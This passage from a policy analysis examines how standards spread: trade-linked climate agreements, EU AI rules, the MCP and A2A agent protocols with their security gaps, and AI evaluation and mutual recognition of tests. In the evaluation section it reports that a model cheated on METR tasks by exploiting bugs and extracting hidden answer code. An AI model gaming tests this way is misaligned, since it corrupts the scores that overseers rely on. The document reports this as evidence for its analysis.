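In their model, N identical countries decide whether to contribute to a public good and join an agreement that puts tariffs on those who don't. Let g be what a country gains by not contributing, and t what free trade with one partner is worth compared with tariffs on both sides. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins trades freely with those k members. If it stays out, it trades freely with the other N − 1 − k outsiders and keeps g. Joining therefore pays if:

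t·k > t·(N − 1 − k) + g

Rearranging gives:

k > (N − 1)/2 + g/(2t)

A country never benefits from joining until more than half of the others have joined. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore find it safer to stay out, even if every country would be better off if all joined. If g is more than t·(N − 1), the value of free trade with every partner, the threat cannot work.

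Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on German university students in groups of five. The instructions referred only to red and black cards, not to trade or public goods. A player gained 3 tokens by not contributing. In an easier version, free trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens, so a player earned more by joining once three of the other four had joined. In a harder version, it was worth 1 token, so a player earned more by joining only if all four others had joined.

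Each group first played five rounds in which trade did not depend on contributing. It then played four more blocks of five rounds, voting before each block on whether to link trade to contributing. Under a unilateral rule, one vote was enough to create the link, and everyone could then choose whether to contribute. Under a multilateral rule, the link needed three votes in the easier version and four in the harder one, and those who had voted for it had to contribute.

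| Version | Voting rule | Groups that tried the link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Unilateral | 19 of 20 | 15 coordinated, 4 failed |
| Easier | Multilateral | 19 of 20 | Almost all coordinated very well |
| Harder | Unilateral | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half coordinated |
| Harder | Multilateral | 15 of 20 | All 15 coordinated |

The multilateral rule was slower to take effect. In the harder version, only 40% of groups created the link at the first vote, compared with all groups under the unilateral rule. But the groups that waited often tried to create it later, while groups that failed under the unilateral rule rarely recovered. By the last block of the harder version, linked groups under the multilateral rule contributed every time and earned 14 tokens per round, compared with 72% of the time and 12.4 tokens under the unilateral rule.

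A non-binding majority vote worked no better than the unilateral rule, so the commitment seems to have mattered more than the vote. States that want to enforce an AI safety duty through trade could create a similar commitment with an agreement under which no member has to comply or impose tariffs until enough others have signed. The success rates are weak evidence of how often trade threats would work in practice, because Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player the same payoffs and tested only cases in which linking could help.

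### European AI rules outside Europe

The European Union (EU) might be able to do for AI what port states did for tankers. Its ability to set standards that the rest of the world follows is called the Brussels Effect. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because making a separate product for Europe would cost more, or other governments may copy the rules.

There is some evidence of the effect among companies. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet legal obligations on transparency, safety and security. Most companies that shape advanced AI are in the United States and China, so developers outside the EU have accepted a European code. But the code is non-binding, and a company may sign it only to prepare for its legal duties in the EU.

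The code's effect on what these companies do elsewhere probably depends on the practice. If a developer trains a model more carefully to satisfy the EU, customers in other countries will usually get the same model, but a developer that has to write a report can send it only to the EU.

Most of the evidence suggests that states are not copying the EU's AI rules. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU have instead moved away from strict regulation, worked through other regional bodies or sought closer relations with the United States or China. Critics say that the EU regulates too much for a place with few leading AI companies and little chip manufacturing. The EU has also shifted its emphasis from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash. Chatham House gives no country-by-country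 count, so a few governments may have followed the EU even if the general conclusion is right.

The EU's threat to close its market may also be less credible than a port state's threat to turn away ships. A port state that refuses one tanker can get its oil from another, but only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, and European businesses would suffer if the EU excluded one of them. Chatham House notes that anxiety about access to the technology has already made many middle powers less willing to regulate strictly.

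### Legal mandates

A government can make companies under its jurisdiction adopt a standard whether or not they gain from it. The same law may be a mandate for one company and a condition of market access for another. A foreign tanker owner can avoid American ballast rules by staying away from American ports, but an owner whose ships trade between American ports cannot.

States can accept legal duties too, but often nobody can force them to comply. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were 30% above that target, and by 2008 the government had given up on meeting it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus another 30% in the next period. But it had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could demand a looser one.

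Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the injured party could itself punish the offender. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin.

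### Three checks

When adopters' gains are hard to estimate, three questions help distinguish a standard that spreads by itself from one that depends on a law or a powerful market.

1. Did companies or states adopt it before any mandate? Mandates in other countries count too. Italian filling stations sold unleaded petrol before Italy formally adopted it, but they did so because Germany had already switched. Companies may also adopt a standard early because they expect a law.

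2. Do they keep it after the mandate ends? The repeal of the American requirement to report computing power makes this check possible for one AI standard. Existing adopters can be misleading, because a shipowner would not tear out ballast tanks after a repeal. It is more informative to see whether new ships have them.

3. Do parties outside the market's reach adopt it? For tankers, these would be ships that never visit a port that enforces the rule. For the EU's code of practice, they would be developers with no European customers and no plans to find any.

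A standard may pass all three checks because it is useful even to a lone adopter, or because someone else has paid to develop it. So it also helps to ask what an adopter would lose if all the others abandoned it. A company that follows ISO/IEC 27001 would still protect its own data, but a company whose agents rely on MCP would lose the tools those agents use.

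## Agent communication protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) have network effects, which makes them good candidates to spread on their own. They also contain safety features, such as login checks and signed identities, but a company can often adopt the interface without these features.

### One task through both protocols

*A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects agents to tools, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects agents to one another.

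Suppose an office manager asks the company's AI assistant to get a broken boiler repaired before Friday. The assistant first needs the boiler's service records and the building's calendar. It reaches each through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications in the protocol's format. The server lists its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and an input specification for each. The model picks a tool, such as one that searches the calendar. The application then sends the server a request with the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns the free dates. If the server needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, it returns a question instead, and the application repeats the request with the answer attached.

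The assistant can't repair a boiler, but a local repair company has an agent that takes bookings. Its agent card, a file at a standard web address, lists the agent's skills and how to contact it. The assistant reads the card and sends a message, and the repair agent opens a task with its own ID. The assistant can check on the task later or ask for a notification when something changes. If the repair agent needs approval, it can pause the task, and the assistant can pass the request to the office manager. The repair agent may use MCP itself to look up prices and engineers' shifts, but it doesn't have to share any of that with the assistant.

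The protocols leave much of the work to developers. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide, that A2A has no standard registry of agents. It also has no precise way to describe a skill, only names, tags and examples. The assistant's developer must therefore decide where to look for a repair agent and how to choose one.

### What a common protocol saves

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP as a replacement for separate connectors. Without a common protocol, connecting each of 5 AI applications to each of 200 tools would take 5 × 200 = 1,000 connectors. With one, each application and tool would implement the protocol once, for a total of 5 + 200 = 205 implementations. Adding a sixth application would take 200 more connectors without the protocol, but only one more implementation with it.

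A common protocol saves work only if applications share tools. If five applications each used 20 tools that no other application wanted, they would need 100 connectors without a common protocol and 105 implementations with one, counting one for each tool and each application. In practice, many applications want the same popular tools. Anthropic released MCP with ready-made servers for several of these, including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

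A2A saves work in a similar way. According to the A2A Protocol project, developers previously had to write new code for each pairing of agents built on different frameworks. Twenty frameworks form 190 pairs but need only 20 implementations of A2A.

A company that doesn't adopt MCP can still reach a tool by writing its own connector, so the reserved share (the part of the benefit that outsiders miss) depends on what a connector costs. Suppose access to a tool is worth 5 to a company that makes an AI application, a connector costs 3, and implementing MCP costs 10. With n tools on the protocol, the company gains 5n − 10 by adopting MCP and 2n by writing connectors. The difference is 3n − 10, so the company is better off adopting MCP once there are at least four tools.

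If AI coding assistants cut the cost of a connector to 0.5, the net gain from adopting MCP becomes 0.5n − 10, which is positive only with at least 21 tools. Cheaper programming weakens the network effect, although it should also make MCP cheaper to implement. The conclusion hardly changes for a general-purpose assistant with thousands of tools available, but a company that needs only a handful may do just as well without MCP.

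### Adoption since 2024

By the time Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, Block and Apollo had already built it into their systems, and several makers of programming tools, including Replit and Sourcegraph, were working with it. Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, later adopted it. When a new version of the MCP specification came out in July 2026, the announcement included supporting statements from Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

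Google introduced A2A in April 2025. IBM merged a similar design, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A later that year. Cisco had also created a project for collaboration between agents. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software, lists both IBM and Cisco among A2A's supporters. Katz and Shapiro's finding that companies with small networks tend to favour compatibility would explain why IBM gave up a separate protocol, though IBM may have had other reasons.

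Anthropic and Google also gave up sole control of their protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, has hosted MCP since December 2025 and accepted A2A in August 2026. A company that builds on a competitor's protocol risks the competitor changing it to suit itself. Shared control reduces that risk, which makes a protocol more attractive even before other companies adopt it.

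The July 2026 version of MCP broke existing software, which gave adopters an occasion to leave. Applications used to open a session with a server, and a service that ran many copies of its server had to track which copy held which session. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. This makes large services easier to run, but developers who relied on sessions have to rewrite their code. Cloudflare and AWS had support ready for the release, but these are early signs from companies the project chose to quote, and they don't show what thousands of smaller developers will do.

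A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, caused a similar break by changing the format of messages. Programs written for the previous version needed a compatibility mode to read them. According to Ghumare, the official JavaScript software kit didn't support the new version until four months later.

### What download and membership counts show

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its four main software kits, which developers use to build MCP applications and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. These figures are good evidence that developers' use of MCP is growing, but they don't measure the number of users. A company's systems may download the same kit each time they rebuild a program, and other software may include the kit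 even if no one uses it.

Downloads can far exceed deployments. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a count by the internet-scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP servers by May 2026, or roughly one for every 24,000 monthly downloads. Many other servers run on users' own computers or inside company networks, where a scan cannot find them, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

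Even visible servers may not stay online for long. In July 2026, Padilla rechecked 464 working servers after three days and could no longer reach 41.6% of them. Padilla attributes this to developers who put servers online quickly and without a security review, though some of the servers may only have been temporarily unreachable.

Membership counts are weaker evidence than downloads. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 146 members, including 97 it had just announced, and it has since passed 300. But its *Projects* page lists ten projects, so a member may care about only one of them. Members also get a say in future standards, which may be worth the fee to a company that hasn't decided what to use. The A2A project claimed more than 150 supporting organisations in both April and August 2026, so either growth had slowed or nobody had updated the figure.

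Knowing how much work passes through the protocols would be more informative. Honeycomb, a company that helps developers monitor software, says in the MCP announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This figure measures use, though it comes from only one company, whose customers are unusually technical.

### Whether network effects explain the spread

MCP passes the first of the three checks for other causes, because companies adopted it without any mandate. The second check, whether adopters stay after a mandate ends, therefore doesn't apply. The closest substitute is the July 2026 break, where the early signs are favourable. The third check is whether parties outside the reach of a powerful market adopt the standard. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so Huawei and Alibaba cannot have adopted MCP to sell tools to Anthropic's customers there.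 They may still want to reach customers elsewhere, but MCP also gives their own agents access to other companies' tools.

MCP spread partly because companies shared its development costs. Anthropic gave away the specification, the software development kits and a set of ready-made servers, and AWS later contributed an extension for long-running tasks. A developer could use all of this even if other companies abandoned MCP. But an MCP server would be of little use without applications that could connect to it, so free software cannot fully explain MCP's spread.

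Large cloud companies have also made adoption easier by building the protocols into their platforms. A customer of Microsoft or AWS may use A2A simply because the platform includes it. This matters more for A2A than for MCP, since most of the evidence for A2A's success is platform support and lists of backers. A2A probably has a network effect, because an agent that uses a shared protocol can work with more partners. But without a standard registry, a company may struggle to find those partners, which reduces the value each new adopter adds.

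### Safety features in the protocols

In both protocols, an application that gets the message format wrong cannot use the server, but many connections work without safety features such as a login, a signature or a record of what happened.

| Feature | Status | Does it gain value as others adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation in MCP | Optional, with detailed rules for those that support it | A common login method does, but the decision to require a login mostly doesn't |
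| Signed agent cards in A2A | Signing is optional and checking is recommended | Yes, because signing and checking depend on each other |
| Tracing of requests in MCP | Standard names for the data, with no general duty to keep it | Yes, among the systems that handle the same task |
| User consent in MCP | A stated principle that each application has to carry out | Very little |

**Authorisation.** Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorisation optional. A server that supports it over the web should follow a set of rules based on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one program access to their account at another service without sharing a password. Many of those rules for checking users are mandatory, but a server can still comply with the specification without checking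 its users at all.

A company that requires a login protects its own data, whatever other companies do. This stand-alone benefit comes with a compliance cost. The Model Context Protocol project says that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. The network effect comes from sharing a common login method. If every application logged in differently, a server's owner would have to support all the methods or turn some users away.

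Applications can also spread a security feature by rejecting services that lack it. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends that login services identify themselves in their replies, so that applications don't confuse one service with another. According to the protocol's release notes (2026), a future version will expect applications to reject replies that lack this information. A login service that didn't identify itself would then lose access to those applications, as tankers without ballast tanks lost access to ports.

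Application makers could treat servers without a login in the same way. Suppose five applications each bring a server's owner business worth 2, and adding a login costs 3. The owner wouldn't add a login if only one application refused to connect, but would if two did, because the owner would then stand to lose 4. The first application to refuse would lose tools in the meantime, so its maker would want to know that another was about to follow. Refusing every server without a login would be a mistake, since a server that only provides a public weather forecast may not need one.

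**Signed identities.** An agent card tells other agents where to send work, so a false card can misdirect it. A2A lets an agent's owner sign the card with a cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect whether the card has changed. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, signing is optional, but applications should check a signature if there is one.

An agent's owner gains little by signing its card until applications start to refuse unsigned cards, but an application that refused them today might find few agents to work with. Signed cards therefore look like a standard that can spread by itself once enough owners and applications use it, but may not reach that point without help. The official software kits reduce the work involved because they already include the code for signing and checking.

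Ghumare explains that a valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the application still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Companies could share lists of trusted keys, and a list would become more useful as more agents appeared on it. Somebody would have to run the list and remove bad entries, which is more a job for an institution than for a protocol.

**Logging.** The July 2026 version of MCP marks the protocol's own logging feature for eventual removal in favor of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about how software runs. It also standardizes the names of the fields that identify a request, so that developers can follow the request from an application through an MCP server to whatever the server calls next.

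Such a trail is complete only if every system that handles the task preserves it. If a task passes through four companies' systems, and each preserves the trail half the time, independently of the others, only one task in 16 leaves a complete trail. If each preserves it 90% of the time, about two in three do. A company that preserves the trail therefore gains more when the others do too. It has a reason to keep records even if the others don't, because they help it find its own faults. It has less reason to let outsiders see them, and neither protocol requires it to.

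The Model Context Protocol's principles require explicit user consent for all data access and operations. The protocol cannot enforce this, because a server receives the same request whether or not the application asked the user first. A proposal by the project would require consent when a user installs a server on their own computer, but it would change only how applications behave, not the protocol's messages.

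One consent rule does affect the messages. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the application, so every question is tied to a request. Earlier versions only recommended this.

Asking users for consent mostly brings stand-alone benefits. Supabase, a database company, says it wants its tools to confirm with users before deleting data or starting a project that costs money. It would have reason to do this even if no other company did, because an angry customer would blame Supabase. But each question slows the user down, and companies that compete on how much their agents can do unaided may ask as few as possible.

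A2A has stricter rules for tasks that pause for approval. An agent must not treat the pause as permission to act, or assume that a credential it received for one step covers later ones. These rules matter most when one agent delegates to another, because a careless agent in the middle could otherwise extend an approval well beyond what the user intended.

### How many servers require a login

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how MCP's optional security features have spread. The team used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that was not an MCP server.

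| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

All of these servers had adopted MCP, but only about three in ten had adopted the login method that its specification recommends. The immediate danger is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the unprotected servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, although one was a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records because its owner had forgotten to protect it. The scan also missed private servers, whose owners may be more careful or may rely on the company network to keep strangers out.

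In a July 2026 measurement, Padilla searched eleven sources, including software registries and directories of MCP servers, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a category that includes servers protected by a fixed key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with no protection and those with a fixed key. Padilla's sample was much smaller and came from different sources, so the gap is not evidence that security got worse.

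Companies that use OAuth may still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth in more detail and found at least one flaw in each. These were less than 5% of the OAuth servers in their sample, and probably more open than most, because they had to accept new applications automatically and allow outsiders to complete a login. The result is still evidence against the hope that careful companies will become secure just by copying a good specification.

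The specification's history may explain some of this. The first version of MCP had no authentication requirements for remote servers, because developers mostly ran servers on their own machines. The March 2025 version added detailed rules, which changed in June and November of that year and again in July 2026. A developer who set up a server early and never updated it would have missed all of them. Neither study measured how many servers improved after each version, which would be the best test of whether security spreads with the protocol after a delay.

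### Wider connection and wider exposure

Critics of rapid adoption can argue that MCP's main benefit, making links easier to build, is also its main danger, because each link is another route by which a fault or an attack can spread. With custom connectors, many of the 1,000 links in the earlier example would never be built, because few would be worth the expense. AI agents increase the danger because they read what a tool returns and may act on it. Padilla describes a compromised server as an "amplifier", since it can influence what an agent does elsewhere, and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting among the 414 servers.

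This danger weakens the network effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose each server is worth 1 to an agent's owner, and a careless one also causes expected losses of 1.5. If 40% of servers are careless, the average server is worth 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4, so new servers still make MCP more attractive. The average new server would make MCP less attractive only if more than two-thirds were careless. Owners can also avoid much of the loss by connecting only to servers they trust.

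Some of the losses fall on other people, such as the customers whose details were in the exposed database. A company that ignores their losses may connect more systems than is good for society. MCP could therefore spread too far for the same reason it spreads so easily, and its popularity is not evidence that the connections are safe.

A flaw in a shared software kit can affect thousands of companies, but so can a fix, whereas the owner of 1,000 separate connectors would have to check each one. The protocol also makes problems easier for researchers and attackers to find. Both studies could examine hundreds or thousands of servers only because all of them answered the same opening message. Neither study compared MCP servers with the custom connectors they replaced, so the results don't show whether MCP has made companies less secure overall.

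### Rival states and agent standards

Companies in both the United States and China use MCP. Huawei and Alibaba use it in their agent platforms. Huawei and Lenovo also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as Gold members in February 2026, though companies may join just to monitor competitors. These are company decisions, and the companies can benefit from them whether or not the Chinese state has endorsed the protocol.

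Chinese developers have also led work on an alternative, the Agent Network Protocol, which lets agents identify themselves to one another without a central registry. A state worried about depending on an American foundation could favour such a protocol. Network effects might do little to stop it, because supporting two protocols takes little extra work. If all 5 applications in the earlier example supported both, each of the 200 tools would need to support only one, and the total would rise from 205 implementations to 210. If the tools also had to support both, the total would be 410, still far fewer than 1,000 connectors. The gain from a common protocol is therefore a reason to have few protocols, but only a weak reason to have exactly one.

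Rival states can share a message format more easily than a system for identifying agents. A Chinese company can use MCP without trusting any American organisation to identify its agents. If applications began to reject agents without a signature from an approved organisation, each state would care which organisations were approved and might insist on its own list. Applications in two states could then use the same protocol and still reject agents from the other state.

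In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and research into agent security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so it cannot make companies require logins or sign their agent cards. But it could help the makers of the most popular applications agree on what they will refuse. A government can also require these features in any agents its agencies buy.

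## Evaluation methods and mutual recognition of tests

When two testers measure an AI model differently, each still gets a score, so people may not notice that the scores mean different things. This mismatch is harder to detect than one between two implementations of a protocol, where the programs fail to connect and their makers soon find out.

Proposals for evaluation standards often combine three things that spread in different ways. The first is shared testing methods and software. The second is mutual recognition, where authorities accept one another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The third is a requirement that developers have their models tested or act on bad results. A company or state may have good reason to adopt one of these and refuse the others.

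### How one model gets several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes back its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

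| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum reasoning effort on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already objected to the generic setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI wants testers to use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize defends the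 Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and now reports both results. ARC Prize seems to be right about ranking models, but the higher score is more useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a capable attacker would choose the best harness available.

Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes the 99.9% figure, which many people then compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The technology site TNW had made the same comparison, which it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness alone, the newer model scored about 8 times as high as the older one, not 13 times as the mixed comparison suggested.

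Testers can also disagree about how to score the same runs. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

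| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Without a common scoring rule, two laboratories could report results that differ by a factor of 24 for identical behaviour, though such a rule wouldn't establish which figure is closest to the truth.

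Common testing rules have a network effect for anyone who produces test results. A company or state institute that follows the rules can compare its results with those of everyone else who does, so it has more results to compare as more testers adopt them. A tester with its own method can read the others' results but cannot tell whether its own are better or worse. People who only read results get much the same benefit without adopting the rules.

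### Joint tests by government institutes

Ten AI safety institutes and similar government offices have tried to develop common methods by testing models together. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States.

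The network ran a pilot in November 2024 and larger exercises in February and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports on the February exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. The July exercise tested AI agents in two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the one on cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises the results of the Singapore-led strand.

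| | Languages, February 2025 | Fraud and leaks by agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models |
| Material | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | About 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Safety result | On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable | In their best languages, the models passed about 57% and 35% of tasks |
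| Disagreement between automated judges and people | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | About 23% and 28% on average for the two judges |

In both exercises, institutes translated the material and Singapore ran the models. Another language model judged the answers, and then people at the institutes judged the same answers in their own languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but not always. In February, for example, English responses did worst on privacy.

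The automated judges were often too lenient, especially when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one February example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its detail seemed to encourage the test.

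Evaluators in different countries can also disagree for good reasons. Canada's institute found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work as a test of copyright infringement, because the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer could therefore fail the test in one country and be harmless in another.

The definition of a pass also affects test results. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in the July exercise failed if it refused a harmless task. A tester that counted every refusal as safe could report a higher pass rate from the same runs.

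In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two other models on the same hacking challenges under the same baseline conditions, then varied those conditions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. A common setting can therefore unintentionally favour one company's model. The models also ran into software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

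In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers model settings, scoring and how to get a model to perform at its best. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance should make evaluations easier to compare.

States don't need to join the network to benefit from much of this work, because the reports are public. India is not a member, but the July exercise covered Hindi and Telugu. The United States skipped that exercise and can still read the results. Outsiders therefore miss little of the benefit of the findings themselves. The network had ten members at its 2024 pilot and still has ten, which is consistent with a weak incentive to join, though it may also have chosen to stay small.

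Members can gain experience and influence over the methods, but not equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of all three exercises. The lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, while the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes had little control over the judges. Adan and colleagues could not establish whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. A state that wants to run its own tests would gain less from such an arrangement than one that only wants its language included.

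### Shared test software

Testers also share software. The UK institute gives away Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, and Singapore gives away Moonshot, which it used in the joint exercises. With these tools, a tester can write a test once and run it on many models.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, used another framework, Harbor, to test models on programming tasks. According to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS first checked its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also found faults in Harbor and contributed the fixes.

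Shared testing software saves each tester the work of writing its own, a large benefit that doesn't depend on how many others use it. It also has a network effect, since more users find more faults and write more tests. A company with its own software misses most of these improvements. Fixing the shared software, however, is closer to a public good, because every user benefits whether or not they help. Shared software can therefore spread without enforcement if a few organisations are willing to maintain it. A government institute is a natural candidate, because better testing is part of its purpose.

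Testers who use the same software can still get results that aren't comparable, because their time limits, prompts or rules on cheating may differ. They also have to agree on these or at least publish them.

### One test instead of several

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in k countries, and each country's authority requires a test that costs T. Without mutual recognition, the developer pays kT. If every authority accepts the others' results, the developer pays T and saves (k − 1)T. With six countries and an invented cost of $2 million per test, the total falls from $12 million to $2 million. The time saved could matter more. If each test took two months and the authorities worked one after another, mutual recognition would cut the wait from a year to two months.

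Developers benefit from mutual recognition, but states adopt it, because only a state can decide to accept a foreign test result. How much a state's developers gain when it joins a group depends on whether the group is open, and tests any developer's model, or closed, and tests only models from developers in member states. The table shows how many tests a developer needs in order to sell its model in all six countries, including its own.

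| Other states in the group | Developer's state joins | Developer's state stays out, open group | Developer's state stays out, closed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If the group is open to developers from non-member states, they can take one test at home and one inside the group, so joining saves them only one test, however many members there are. If the group is closed to them, joining saves one test for each existing member. Mutual recognition therefore has a strong network effect only if the group excludes outside developers. Excluding them would make states more eager to join but make testing more expensive for everyone outside.

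A state that accepts foreign results also risks developers choosing the most lenient authority. Repeated tests can catch faults that a single test would miss. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault, six independent tests by different authorities would all miss it only about once in 16,000 times. But if all six authorities used the same method, they would probably miss many of the same faults. Common methods therefore make repeated tests less useful, which is part of the reason they make recognition safer to accept.

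States are more likely to accept one another's results if they also agree on what counts as dangerous. Fort argues that testing standards best suit like-minded countries because such standards reflect the members' values and appetite for risk. For the United States and China, Fort recommends starting with process standards, such as plans for responding to incidents. The copyright problem in the joint tests suggests that even friendly states would need to exclude some questions.

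### The Common Criteria for IT security

States already recognise one another's tests of IT security under the Common Criteria, a set of published rules for evaluating products. Licensed laboratories evaluate the products and national authorities issue the certificates. The Common Criteria portal lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia and the Netherlands among the members. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* distinguishes authorizing participants, which issue certificates, from consuming participants, which agree to accept them.

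Recognition depends on which authority issued the certificate, so the arrangement resembles the open group in the example. A company may be able to get most of the savings even if its own government never joins. A state might join anyway because, like the consuming participants, it could rely on tested products without paying for its own certification scheme. This benefit grows with the number of authorities issuing certificates, though a state could presumably accept the certificates without joining.

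The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) has lasted since 2000, but its members limit which of one another's certificates they recognize. Evaluations have assurance levels from EAL 1 to EAL 7, with stricter checks at higher levels. The original arrangement covered certificates up to EAL 4. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the 2014 version generally covers only certificates up to EAL 2 or those that follow a collaborative protection profile, a jointly agreed set of requirements for one type of product.

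The European Union has since created its own certification scheme using the Common Criteria. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has had to set out procedures for running the two side by side. A region can therefore join a wide arrangement and still want a separate one, much as companies can support two agent protocols.

In AI, states might similarly recognise foreign tests for fraud or weak safeguards in a particular language, while keeping their own tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. This would save less than in the six-country example, because the most sensitive tests are probably also among the most expensive. Because developers often update their models, authorities would also have to agree on when a change was large enough to require a new test.

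### When a common test stops working

A test can become less accurate because many people use it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from public software projects, and a model has to fix each one without seeing the automated tests that will check its work. OpenAI published it in 2024 after experts had removed faulty problems from an earlier version, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

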